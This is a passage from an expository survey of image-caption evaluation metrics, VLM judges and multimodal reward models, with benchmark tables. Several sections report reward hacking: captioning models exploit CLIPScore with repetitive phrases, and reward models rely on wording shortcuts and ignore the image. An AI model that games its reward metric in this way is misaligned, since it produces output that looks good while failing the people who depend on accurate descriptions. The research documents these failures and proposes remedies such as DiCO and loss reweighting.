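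The captions themselves are much clearer evidence. Before the second stage, the model described one photograph as "a dog laying on a rug with a tennis ball". After training on CLIPScore, its caption for the same photograph mentioned the rug twice and a white ball three times. Ma and colleagues report similar problems in nearly all the captions for the test images.

Even the captioning model trained on UMIC repeated itself. UMIC had learned to reject captions that repeat single words, as in "suitcase suitcase", because its own training included such examples, but the captioning model repeated whole phrases, as in "with a white ball with a white ball".

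### Why correlation didn't reveal the flaw

Ma and colleagues then tried to repair CLIPScore. For each of the 113,287 training images, they took a human caption as the good example and the repetitive caption from the CLIPScore-trained model as the bad one, and retrained CLIP to tell them apart. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the human captions alone.

They compared the versions on the Flickr8K expert ratings and on a new test called Flaws Caption. Flaws Caption has 5,000 images, each with five human captions and five flawed ones. A metric passes on an image if it gives the highest score to a human caption, which would happen half the time by chance.

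| Version | τ × 100 with expert ratings | Flaws Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIPScore | 53.5 | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuned on human captions | 57.4 | 56.3% |
| Retrained with the bad captions | 56.3 | 96.6% |

(Their τ for the original CLIPScore is higher than the 51.2 that Hessel and colleagues reported, so these values are best compared only with each other.)

Anyone choosing by τ would pick the fine-tuned version, which is hardly better than chance at recognizing the flawed captions. A captioning model that the researchers trained on it described a bed as "next to a window with a window view of a window". UMIC passed in only 31.3% of cases and gave a flawed caption the top score in the rest.

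Correlation couldn't reveal this because the human-written captions in Flickr8K-Expert don't repeat the same phrase three times. Two metrics could score repetitive captions in opposite ways and still get the same τ. Learning to reject repetition therefore didn't improve the retrained metric's correlation with the expert ratings, which was slightly lower than that of the version trained only on human captions.

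The 96.6% is less general than it looks because the test contains the same kinds of flaws that the metric had just been trained to reject. Ma and colleagues also ran a better check by training a captioning model on the repaired metric. The captions they print from this run are short and readable. For a photograph of scissors beside a piece of cloth, the original model described a cake, while the new one wrote "a blue pair of scissors next to a blue cloth". But Ma and colleagues describe only one round of repair, so it is unclear whether longer training would have found a new exploit.

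The only judge of these captions was GPT-4V, a VLM. For each of the 5,000 test images, it received the captions from eight models in one prompt and rated each caption from 0 to 1. On a 100-point scale, captions from the model trained with the repaired metric averaged 5.7 points higher than those from the model trained only by imitation. They also averaged at least 19 points higher than captions from the models trained with the unrepaired metrics, which therefore scored at least 13 points below imitation alone.

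GPT-4V was prompted to consider repetition, the flaw that the repair had targeted. The prompt also listed the models' captions in a fixed order, and VLM judges can be sensitive to order. The ratings support the claim that the repair made captions more readable, but they are weaker evidence that it made them more accurate.

### DiCO changes the training instead

Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*, left the metric as it was and limited how far the captioning model could move in pursuit of a high score. In their method, DiCO, the model writes five captions for an image, and CLIPScore or PAC-S picks the best. Training then minimizes

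−log σ( β log [p(w)/p₀(w)] − β Σᵢ γᵢ log [p(lᵢ)/p₀(lᵢ)] ),

where w is the winning caption and the lᵢ are the four losers. p is the probability that the model gives to a caption, p₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and σ is the curve from the Bradley–Terry model. The weights γᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for losers that scored far below the winner.

At the start, p equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If the winner becomes twice as likely and the losers stay the same, the loss falls to 0.63 with the paper's β of 0.2. Each further move in the right direction reduces the loss by less. A larger β makes these reductions shrink sooner, which keeps the model closer to its starting point.

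The table compares DiCO with self-critical training. An automatic check determined which captions were grammatical.

| Training | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Grammatical captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.758 | 126.6 | not given |
| Self-critical, on CLIPScore | 0.865 | 1.1 | 2.6% |
| DiCO, on CLIPScore | 0.837 | 82.6 | 95.4% |
| Self-critical, on PAC-S | 0.805 | 51.1 | 72.6% |
| DiCO, on PAC-S | 0.812 | 89.1 | 94.3% |

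Self-critical training on CLIPScore produced the highest CLIPScore but almost no grammatical captions. DiCO kept most of the increase in CLIPScore and nearly all the grammar. Under self-critical training, PAC-S was a safer reward than CLIPScore. *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* (2024) reports the same pattern for PAC-S++, an improved version. Self-critical training with PAC-S++ as the reward gave a CIDEr of 36.3 or 51.8, depending on the size of the CLIP model, compared with 1.1 or 1.4 with CLIPScore as the reward.

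People also compared captions from two models trained on PAC-S, one with DiCO and one with self-critical training. They preferred the DiCO model's captions by a modest margin, 59% of the time for correctness and 55% for helpfulness to someone who can't see the image, counting ties as half. "Correctness" covered both grammar and agreement with the image, so the result doesn't show whether DiCO's captions contain fewer invented objects. The published comparisons also don't include the model trained only by imitation.

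DiCO keeps the captioning model from fully exploiting the flaws in CLIPScore, though the flaws remain. It still needs references to do this well. Moratelli and colleagues ended each run when the validation images' score peaked on RefCLIPScore or its PAC-S equivalent, both of which use human captions.

They also tried a reward model trained on human ratings from Flickr8K and Composite, which cover about 50,000 captions of 3,500 images. Using it as the reward cut CIDEr from 126.6 to 57.9 and slightly lowered CLIPScore. They attribute this to the small amount of data. The type of caption probably mattered too, since many of the ratings were for human captions paired with the wrong photograph.

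### Where these metrics stood in 2025

In 2025, Sarto and colleagues compared the published results for more than 20 metrics. The table below shows a selection. The second PAC-S row uses a larger CLIP model. DENEB was trained on human ratings and uses both references and the image. FLEUR gets its score from a VLM with 13 billion parameters.

| Metric | Flickr8K-Expert (τ × 100) | Polaris (τ × 100) | Pascal-50S | FOIL |
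|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 43.9 | 52.1 | 80.1% | 85.7% |
| CLIPScore | 51.2 | 52.3 | 80.9% | 87.2% |
| UMIC | 46.8 | 49.8 | 85.1% | – |
| PAC-S | 54.3 | 52.3 | 82.4% | 89.9% |
| PAC-S, larger | 55.5 | 52.4 | 82.2% | 91.9% |
| DENEB | 56.8 | – | 87.8% | 95.4% |
| FLEUR | 53.0 | – | 83.2% | 96.8% |

Sarto and colleagues conclude that there is a significant gap between the older metrics and the newer ones. The gap exists on Flickr8K-Expert, but CIDEr, CLIPScore and PAC-S are practically tied on Polaris, which includes captions from ten captioning models. On Nebula, which extends Polaris to about three times as many images, CIDEr is slightly ahead with 48.1, compared with 47.2 for PAC-S and 46.9 for CLIPScore. Much of CLIPScore's original advantage thus seems to depend on the unusual captions in the older datasets.

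The comparison also understates how well CIDEr can detect hallucinations, because the 85.7% on FOIL is its result with one reference. In the 2023 paper on PAC-S, Sarto and colleagues gave CIDEr four references and measured 94.1%. Of the metrics in the 2025 comparison that use only the image, just FLEUR scores higher. CIDEr dates from 2014 and never receives the image, but with four human-written references it could find a wrong noun more reliably than any of the CLIP-based metrics without references.

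FLEUR has a lower τ on the expert ratings than either version of PAC-S but does clearly better on FOIL. Adding references to FLEUR lowers its τ further, to 51.9, and raises its FOIL accuracy to 97.3%, the best in the comparison.

Scores on FOIL are now so high that it will soon be unable to distinguish the best metrics. Sarto and colleagues regard it as a test of simpler errors and call for new tests with wrong attributes, relations and actions. Ahmadi and Agrawal's pairs already cover some of these errors, but the comparison doesn't include them. It also doesn't test what happens when a model is trained on any of the metrics.

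## Long captions and the change to model judges

Almost all the tests so far used captions of about ten words, but VLMs and the people who write references for them now write paragraphs. The human descriptions in DOCCI, a 2024 collection of photographs, average 136 words. CIDEr and CLIPScore fail on texts this long, and many researchers now use language models or VLMs as judges instead.

### Why the older metrics failed

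In *The Devil is in the EOS*, Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025) call CIDEr "highly unreliable" for detailed captions. They trained three captioning models to write longer captions and compared them with TinyLLaVA, a small VLM trained to describe images in detail. The table shows the CIDEr scores on three datasets.

| | 26-word references | 45-word references | 136-word references |
|---|---|---|---|
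| Three original models | 16.9–21.9 | 0.9–1.7 | 0.0 |
| Same models, trained to write more | 12.8–38.0 | 5.4–12.0 | 0.0–0.5 |
| TinyLLaVA | 3.6 | 6.5 | 2.2 |

The scores with the longest references are too close to zero to be meaningful. With the shortest references, TinyLLaVA ranks last, although it was clearly the best on the paper's two other measures.

The paper's explanation is that longer references contain more n-grams and so more chances for a mismatch. CIDEr-D's length penalty is probably at least as important, if the paper used that version of the metric, as most captioning code does. With that penalty, a 120-word caption keeps only 3% of its score against a 136-word reference, and a 60-word caption keeps almost none.

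CLIPScore has a different problem with long captions because CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens of text. In *VELA*, Matsuda, Wada and colleagues (2025) tried scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results. On one of their two test sets, agreement with human ratings of how thoroughly a caption covers the image then fell from 24.5 to −8.6 (τ × 100). This may be because an average over sentences doesn't go up when a caption covers more of the image.

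The typical errors have changed too. According to *PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025), metrics like CIDEr and SPICE were tuned to catch mistakes that are now uncommon, such as naming the wrong object. Long descriptions often attach the right words to the wrong thing. In one of the paper's examples, the man on the right of a painting pours water. BLEU, METEOR, CIDEr and SPICE all scored a description that has the man in the center pouring above the correct one.

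CAPTURE, a metric designed for long captions, matches objects, attributes and relations as SPICE does, and it too can give high scores to badly written captions. When Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva prevented one model from ending its captions, it strung together several short captions and bits of web text. The model's CAPTURE score rose from 38.9 to 46.7, while GPT-4's rating of the captions' coherence fell from 3.1 to 2.1 out of 5.

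### Judges with and without the image

The first language model judges worked from text alone. They compared a caption with human references, as CIDEr does, but could recognize that "a guy in a vest" and "a man in a life jacket" may be the same person. VDC-Score, from 2024, turns the reference into questions and answers, and a language model checks whether the caption agrees with them. *CapProbe* (2026) still uses a text-only judge to compare 13 recent VLMs. The judge answers multiple-choice questions about the image from the caption alone.

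Ananthram and colleagues propose PoSh, a metric that splits a caption and its reference into objects, attributes and relations. It scores mistakes by having a language model estimate how well the reference supports each part of the caption, and omissions by having the model estimate how well the caption covers each part of the reference.

Even a 136-word reference leaves out some details, and a text-only judge can't check what a caption says about them. A VLM judge gets the photograph, so it could. FLEUR, the VLM-based metric in the 2025 comparison by Sarto and colleagues, works this way.

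Ananthram and colleagues still prefer references, because a VLM judge may be built from the same components as the model it judges and could misread an image in the same way. They consider this dangerous when the descriptions are for people who can't see the image.

### CapArena

For CapArena, Cheng and colleagues collected 6,522 human judgments comparing 14 VLMs with each other and with the human descriptions from DOCCI. The descriptions were anonymous, and annotators could declare a tie. The platform more often selected pairs of models for which another vote would reduce the uncertainty most.

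The annotators were graduate students in language processing, including four of the paper's authors. They were told to penalize hallucinations strictly, to treat the shorter of two equally informative captions as at least as good, and to imagine describing the image to a visually impaired person.

In human votes, GPT-4o's descriptions did as well as the human-written ones or slightly better. In the 2015 COCO challenge, machines had beaten people only on the automatic metrics. The human writers sometimes missed details that GPT-4o mentioned, such as a poster in a window behind a yacht.

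The automatic methods should be compared with the paper's 68.3% figure for human agreement, which counts a tie as a third possible verdict, rather than with the annotators' 78.2% agreement with each other. The ranking correlations in the table are Spearman correlations, which compare positions in two rankings. The last column is calculated from the published Kendall's τ values for the 14 VLMs, which form 91 pairs.

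| Method | Receives | Agreement on single comparisons | Correlation with human ranking | Model pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | image | 68.3% | – | – |
| GPT-4o with reference | image, reference | 62.7% | 0.943 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | image | 62.8% | 0.930 | 82 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | image | 60.6% | 0.921 | 81 |
| VDC-Score | reference | 55.7% | 0.890 | 79 |
| METEOR | reference | 57.6% | 0.785 | 72 |
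| Longer caption wins | neither | 58.5% | 0.710 | 72 |
| CIDEr | reference | 38.4% | −0.279 | 36 |
| CLIPScore | image | 32.5% | −0.574 | 25 |

CIDEr and CLIPScore tend to rank better models lower. Random guessing that chose ties as often as people do would agree with them at least a third of the time, so CLIPScore also does worse than guessing on individual comparisons.

The VLM judges are the best automatic methods here. GPT-4o agrees with people 74% of the time when the two models are far apart in quality and 56% when they are close, while people agree with each other 81% and 62% of the time, respectively.

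VDC-Score's judge never receives the image, yet in the ranking column it orders only two fewer pairs correctly than LLaVA-OneVision, which receives it. A high ranking score therefore doesn't show that a judge uses the image, since a judge with a good reference can rank models well without it.

### How a metric can be right on captions and wrong on models

METEOR agrees with people more often than VDC-Score does on single comparisons, but it ranks the models less accurately. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Model A writes accurate captions of medium length, model B writes long ones with some invented details, and model C writes short, vague ones. Two judges compare each pair of models on 100 photographs. One judge reverses the human verdict at random 30% of the time, and the other always picks the longer caption.

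| | People | Judge with random errors | Longer caption wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60 | 54 | 0 |
| A beats C | 90 | 66 | 100 |
| B beats C | 80 | 62 | 100 |
| Agreement with people | – | 70% | 70% |
| Ranking | A, B, C | A, B, C | B, A, C |

Both judges agree with people on 210 of the 300 comparisons. The random errors shrink the margins between the models but don't change their ranking. The length rule is mostly right on the easy comparisons with C, which hides that it always picks the wordier model between A and B.

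Cheng and colleagues measured this kind of bias by comparing each model's win rate under a metric with its win rate among people. The average difference was 4.4 percentage points for GPT-4o and 8.2 for METEOR. They conclude that GPT-4o's disagreements with people are more likely to be random than to disadvantage particular models.

### The 94.3% correlation

CapArena-Auto is an automatic benchmark based on these results. GPT-4o compares a new model's captions for 600 photographs with those of three baseline models, using both the image and a human reference. Each win adds a point and each loss subtracts one. A test costs $4. The resulting ranking of models has a correlation of 0.943 with the human ranking, compared with 0.859 when METEOR scores the captions against the DOCCI references.

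This is the strongest evidence in favor of VLM judges. No earlier metric did nearly as well on long captions, and a team choosing between ordinary captioning models can reasonably rely on this result. The exact figure is less certain, because 14 models are hardly more than the 12 systems that Hessel and colleagues considered too few. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.98.

It also doesn't show whether the judge notices hallucinations. The annotators gave a single verdict that combined accuracy, coverage and everything else. Models that hallucinate less are probably better in other ways too, so a judge could rank them correctly by rewarding rich and fluent descriptions. To test this, researchers need separate human judgments of errors, which are slow to collect. For DOCENT, a collection of descriptions of artworks, Ananthram and colleagues had art history students mark every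 mistake and omission in 300 descriptions. Each description took 18 minutes, compared with under two and a half minutes for a CapArena vote. On DOCENT, PoSh agreed with the students better than GPT-4o did, even though PoSh never receives the image.

The human ranking covers only 14 existing VLMs, so the other open question is what happens with models trained to win such comparisons. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that win rates can be a poor measure of accuracy. The researchers trained a captioning model with rewards for statements that match a reference. In CapArena-style comparisons on one dataset, it beat the model it started from by 133 to 6, not counting ties. But on DCScore, which checks a caption's individual statements, it improved only from 0.507 to 0.526, and another model scored 0.552. The trained model's captions had grown from 257 to 412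 tokens on average, but length can't be the whole explanation for its wins, because it also beat the higher-scoring model, whose captions were even longer, by 89 to 8.

### VELA and ITIScore

VELA is one of two newer metrics that give separate scores for different qualities of a long caption. Matsuda and colleagues trained it on LongCap-Arena, their collection of 32,246 human judgments of captions from ten models. People rated descriptiveness (how much of the image the caption covers), relevance (whether objects, attributes and relations are correct) and fluency. VELA uses a language model to compare the caption with reference captions, and a version of CLIP for longer texts to compare it with the image.

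The table shows agreement (τ × 100) with human ratings of relevance on two held-out test sets. Of the three ratings, relevance is the closest to visual grounding.

| | Test set A | Test set B |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 6.7 | −3.4 |
| CLIPScore | 18.6 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o, without references | 36.8 | 37.3 |
| VELA without its image part | 35.8 | 49.5 |
| VELA | 40.0 | 52.3 |
| Individual people | 46.6 | 52.6 |

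The "superhuman performance" the paper reports applies to descriptiveness and fluency. On relevance, VELA is still below individual people. VELA also gets most of its agreement with people from comparing texts. Without the image part, it keeps at least 89% of its τ on both test sets, while the image part alone reaches a τ of only 11.9 and 28.8.

In this study, GPT-4o gave a relevance score of 0.9 to a caption that mentions a bench and two parked cars that aren't in the image. Human raters gave the caption 0.47, and VELA gave it 0.46. Matsuda and colleagues picked this example to show VELA's strengths, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

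In *ITIScore*, Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026) check a caption by having an image generator draw a new picture from it. A VLM receives the original image, the new picture and the caption, and a small trained network turns the VLM's output into scores. If the caption of the horse photograph wrongly mentions a farmer, the new picture will probably contain one and differ visibly from the original. But the generator also makes up whatever the caption leaves out, so some differences between the pictures don't come from errors in the caption.

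Xu and colleagues validated ITIScore on 40,800 short and long captions from ten VLMs, each rated by 15 people. Its τ for the relevance of long captions was 60.7, compared with 45.4 for GPT-5 as a judge and 10.0 for CLIPScore. Part of this lead comes from training on ratings of the same ten models. On LongCap-Arena, which they did not train on, the lead over GPT-5 shrank from 15 points to 4 (46.5 against 42.5). The new picture still seems to help, since adding it to an untrained VLM judge raised the τ for relevance from 40.5 to 50.7.

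### Finding the wrong words

A single score for a 200-word caption doesn't show which parts are wrong. Hu and colleagues checked six VLMs' captions against human references and found that the share of sentences contradicting the reference was about ten percentage points higher in the middle half of the caption than in the first quarter. Minimal-error pairs could show whether a judge detects such mistakes, but *BEiTScore* points out that existing tests of this kind still focus on short captions.

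In *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini-3-Pro described 1,000 images, including photographs, charts, screenshots, movie frames and posters, in just over 200 words each on average. Professional annotators corrected the factual errors and changed as little else as possible, so the changed words show where the errors were. The annotators found errors in 26% of the descriptions of natural photographs and 90% of those of posters.

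The tested models had to copy each caption and mark the wrong words. Precision is the share of marked words that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong words that the model marked. The researchers made a second version by inserting errors into the corrected captions. To avoid a text-only shortcut like the one in FOIL, they had GPT-5.2 look for the inserted errors without the image and removed the ones it found.

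| Model | Precision, real errors | Recall, real errors | Precision, inserted errors | Recall, inserted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Seed2.0-pro | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

The best models miss most of the real errors, and most of the words they mark as errors are correct. Errors in spatial relations are the most common and among the hardest to find, while misread text is easier to find. Models also overlook errors that are plausible in the setting. For example, one caption lists a Safari icon in a Mac's dock, where it normally is, but the screenshot doesn't show one, and most of the models missed the error. Captioning models in 2018 mentioned forks next to plates when there were none, for much the same reason.

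Some of the low scores may come from how Wang and colleagues calculate them. The published F1 scores are sometimes lower than both precision and recall, which is only possible if they are averages over captions. About 37% of the captions contain no errors, and the paper doesn't explain how it scores these. If they count as zero, the highest possible recall is 0.63. Even then, the best model would find only about a quarter of the wrong words in the other captions. The scoring is also strict, since a model loses precision if it marks "a red hat" when only "red" is wrong.

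Inserted errors are much easier to find than real ones, and many tests of judges use them. The versions with inserted and real errors rank the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.86 for F1. Inserted errors are useful for choosing the better of two judges, but they greatly overstate how many real mistakes either one would catch.

Picking the better of two captions may be easier than marking every error. If only one caption mentions a farmer, the judge can compare the two and find that detail to check. DetailVerifyBench doesn't test this, and newer models may do better at both tasks. But a judge that grades one long caption at a time has no second caption to compare, and the errors it misses add up if a model is trained on its grades. Suppose it detects one in four invented details and credits the other three as true. Inventing details then raises the average score unless the penalty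 for each detected invention is at least three times the credit for a detail accepted as true.

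## Reward models that predict preferences from text alone

A VLM judge gets its instructions in a prompt, while a multimodal reward model learns what to reward from thousands of pairs of answers. If the better answers tend to be worded differently from the worse ones, the model can learn to reward the wording and ignore the image. In 2025, researchers removed the images from three common collections of such pairs and trained reward models on the remaining text. These models were almost as accurate as those trained with the images.

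### How preference pairs become a score

To build a reward model, developers usually take a finished VLM and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, r. For each pair of answers, training then minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss,

loss = −log σ(r(better answer) − r(worse answer)),

which is small when the better answer scores well above the worse one.

Suppose the two answers are captions of the horse photograph. The better one mentions the horse resting its head on the rail, and the worse one mentions the farmer who isn't there. At first, the model gives them scores of 0.4 and 0.9. The predicted chance that people prefer the better caption is then σ(−0.5), or 38%, and the loss is 0.97. Training raises the first score and lowers the second. Once the scores are 1.1 and 0.1, the chance is 73% and the loss is 0.31.

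A model that ignored the photograph and learned only that captions mentioning bystanders tend to be worse would have the same loss. Anything the image adds equally to both scores cancels out, so the image can help only if the model relates it to what each caption says. This is harder to learn than a pattern in the wording.

### Two early warnings

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained LLaVA-RLHF, which they describe as the first VLM trained by reinforcement learning from human preferences. They paid workers about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons and told them to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, considering helpfulness only to break ties. The resulting reward model still missed some hallucinations, which the researchers attributed to the same weakness in the VLM they had built it from.

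The reward model received more text to prevent reward hacking. For COCO photographs, it received the five human captions along with the image and the answer. The reward also included penalties for long answers and for wrong answers to questions with a known solution. In the table, LLaVA-Bench measures general answer quality, and MMHal-Bench measures hallucination on a scale from 0 to 6. Higher scores are better on both.

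| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| With captions and penalties | 94.1 | 2.1 |

The ordinary reward model made the answers look much better without making them more accurate. Sun and colleagues explain that the VLM learned to write longer answers. The captions and penalties helped, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects, and MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions. The captions also have the same gaps here as they do in CIDEr.

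*mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found signs that preference training could ignore images altogether. The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a VLM on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using a loss much like DiCO's. When they removed all the images from 10,000 training pairs, a small VLM called Bunny scored about the same or slightly better on MMHal-Bench than it did after training with images.

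Their remedy adds pairs in which only the image differs, so the wording of the answer can't help. The VLM has to assign the answer a higher probability with the original image than with a random crop of it. They also added a term that keeps good answers from becoming less likely. After ordinary DPO, 44.3% of Bunny's responses contained an invented object, compared with 27.0% after the new method. Some of this improvement may come from describing less of the image, since on another test the share of the image's objects that Bunny mentioned fell from 74.1% to 67.4%.

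### Training without the images

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested reward models directly. They built them from InternVL2-8B, a VLM with 8 billion parameters, and trained each on one of three datasets:

- VLFeedback: GPT-4V judged four answers to each of about 79,000 instructions.
- POVID: a program injected hallucinations into about 16,000 good answers to make the worse ones.
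- RLHF-V: people corrected the mistakes in about 5,000 answers written by models.

The table shows how often the reward models scored the better answer higher in test pairs from the same dataset. None of the test images appeared in training.

| Images | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training and testing | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% | – |
| In training only | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% | 2.8 points |
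| In testing only | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% | 1.4 points |
| In neither | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% | 1.2 points |

The second row shows how ordinary reward models score when tested without images. Although they were trained with images, their scores fell by only 2.8 points. A model that never had any images scored slightly higher than these models did without them.

These results alone don't prove that the models learned anything wrong. An answer can contradict itself or get a sum wrong, and a good reward model should detect such errors without the image. But POVID's worse answers are supposed to be worse because they contradict the image, and a model given no images identified 99.5% of them.

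### Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets

A reward model that has learned what makes an answer about an image good should also work on other datasets of such answers. Li, Wen and colleagues therefore tested each ordinary reward model on the other two datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
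| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Accuracy averaged 91.4% on familiar data and 68.1% on unfamiliar data. The model with the perfect score on POVID did worse than guessing on RLHF-V. The amount of training data was not the main reason for this gap, since a model trained on only 3,000 VLFeedback instructions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, nearly the same as the model trained on all 79,000.

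Some decline was to be expected, because the datasets define "better" differently. VLFeedback records GPT-4V's overall preferences, while RLHF-V records people's corrections. To find out how much the text-only shortcuts mattered, the researchers split the unfamiliar test pairs by whether the model trained without images got them right, then measured the ordinary model's accuracy on each group. The ordinary model was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong than on the rest, with a range from 14.2 to 57.5 across the six combinations of datasets.

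If the text-only model gets 60% of the unfamiliar pairs right, an overall accuracy of 68% and a gap of 39.5 points mean that the ordinary model is right on 84% of those pairs and 44% of the others. Its accuracy is therefore below the 50% expected by chance on the pairs where the wording is misleading.

The gap also reflects factors other than shortcuts. Both models start from the same VLM, and some pairs are mislabeled or hard for any model, so even two models that didn't use shortcuts would tend to fail on the same pairs. But shared difficulty can't easily explain why images made so little difference on the familiar data.

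### Why the wording gives away the answer

When POVID's program injects a hallucination into a good answer, it often adds a description that the question didn't ask for. If someone asks about the color of the fence in the horse photograph, for example, the good answer is "The fence is red", and the altered one is "The fence is red, and a farmer is leaning on it". A reward model can learn that unrequested details are bad and apply that rule without the photograph. But it would then prefer "The fence is blue" to a correct answer that mentions the horses. Li, Wen and colleagues slightly changed the wording of two POVID answers in this way, and both the text-only model and the ordinary one failed to prefer the correct answer. FOIL had a similar problem, because its replaced nouns were recognizable without the image.

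Length is another clue to the preferred answer, which is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. A model that learned from POVID to pick the shorter answer would usually be wrong on RLHF-V, which may partly explain the 47.8%.

The researchers then removed test pairs until the better answer was equally likely to be the shorter or the longer one. A rule based only on length would now be right half the time, but the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly, so they must have relied mostly on other patterns in the wording. Developers can balance length because it is known and easy to measure, but nobody has a full list of the other patterns.

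Larger models and more detailed images helped only a little. Versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters all did poorly when trained on POVID and tested on RLHF-V. Dividing the images into more parts, which gave the model more detail, somewhat improved accuracy on unfamiliar data, but going from 6 parts to 12 barely reduced the gap between the two groups of pairs.

### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

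Li, Wen and colleagues use the shortcut to find the pairs that don't have it. They train a text-only reward model alongside the ordinary one and multiply the ordinary model's loss on each pair by

weight = L(text) / (L(text) + L(image)),

where L(text) is the Bradley–Terry loss of the text-only model and L(image) that of the model with images.

If the model with images gives the better answer an 80% chance on each of two pairs, its loss on each is 0.22. On the first pair, the text-only model gives the better answer a 90% chance, so its loss is 0.11 and the pair's weight is 0.32. On the second, it gives the better answer a 20% chance, so its loss is 1.61 and the weight is 0.88. The second pair counts almost three times as much because the text alone favors the worse answer, and the image is needed to correct that. Developers discard the text-only model after training, so the finished reward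 model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

This raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on familiar ones from 91.4% to 90.2%. The small loss makes sense because the shortcuts work on familiar data. The gap between the pairs the text-only model got right and those it got wrong also shrank in all six combinations. That is evidence of less reliance on text, though an image-swap test would show more directly whether the scores now depend on the image.

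Each reward model also chose the best of 64 answers from InternVL2-8B, and GPT-4o graded the chosen answers. MM-Vet covers a range of visual skills, and MMHal-V is a version of MMHal-Bench in which the grader also receives the image.

| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, ordinary | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
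| POVID, ordinary | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, ordinary | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

In three of the nine cases, choosing with an ordinary reward model gave worse results than not choosing at all. Reweighting helped in every case, but by very different amounts. On the hallucination test, reweighting made a clear difference only for POVID, and the test's grader was itself a VLM judge.

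Reweighting also can't add information that the training data lacks. If the wording alone reveals the preferred response in nearly every pair, as in POVID, the model has few pairs from which to learn to use the image. The reweighted models still scored almost 12 points lower on unfamiliar data.

### How the benchmarks are built

Most developers compare reward models on a few public benchmarks. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) collected 1,250 deliberately difficult pairs of answers for *VL-RewardBench*. For the 932 pairs about hallucinations and general questions, they had four small VLMs judge a large pool of existing pairs and kept only those that all four got wrong. People then removed unclear cases and wrong labels. The other 318 pairs answer exam and math questions, and the two answers in each pair are within 10% of each other in length. On a sample of 100 pairs, the annotators' agreement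 averaged 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The better answers aren't systematically longer or shorter.

The filter makes scores hard to interpret. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four small VLMs, was right on only 28.3% of the final pairs. A judge that always disagreed with it would therefore score about 72%, higher than GPT-4o's 65.8%. On randomly chosen pairs, Gemini models scored above 95%.

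The VL-RewardBench paper also checks whether the benchmark predicts how useful a judge is. Six VLMs each chose among eight answers to exam questions, and the resulting improvement had a correlation above 0.9 with their scores on the benchmark. This is good evidence that the benchmark predicts a judge's usefulness on exam questions, but it doesn't show that the benchmark predicts how well a judge avoids hallucinated answers.

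*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 answer pairs on topics from captioning to math, coding and safety. Three annotators judged each long answer to a general question. After the instructions changed to focus on major errors and omissions, the share of unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 61% to 75%. For math and knowledge questions, both answers come from the same VLM, so a judge can't use differences between models' styles as a shortcut. Experts also discarded answers that reached the right result through faulty reasoning.

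Other parts of the benchmark are easier to solve from text. In 508 pairs, the question is something like whether the person in a photograph is rich or poor, and the better answer is always "unclear". A reward model that has learned to prefer "unclear" gets all of them right. In another 300 pairs, the better answer is the original code for a formula or table and the worse one is a VLM's attempt to reproduce it, so a model could choose correctly by learning to recognize machine-written code.

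Neither paper's main text reports a blind baseline, so it is unclear how much of a given score requires the image. The table shows scores from September 2025 that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compiled in *BaseReward*. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) and BaseReward output a number directly, while R1-Reward writes out its reasoning and then picks an answer.

| | VL-RewardBench | Its hallucination pairs | Multimodal RewardBench | Its "unclear" pairs |
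|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 67.6% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.3% | 70.7% | 71.9% | 72.0% |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward | 65.8% | 62.5% | 66.6% | 89.9% |
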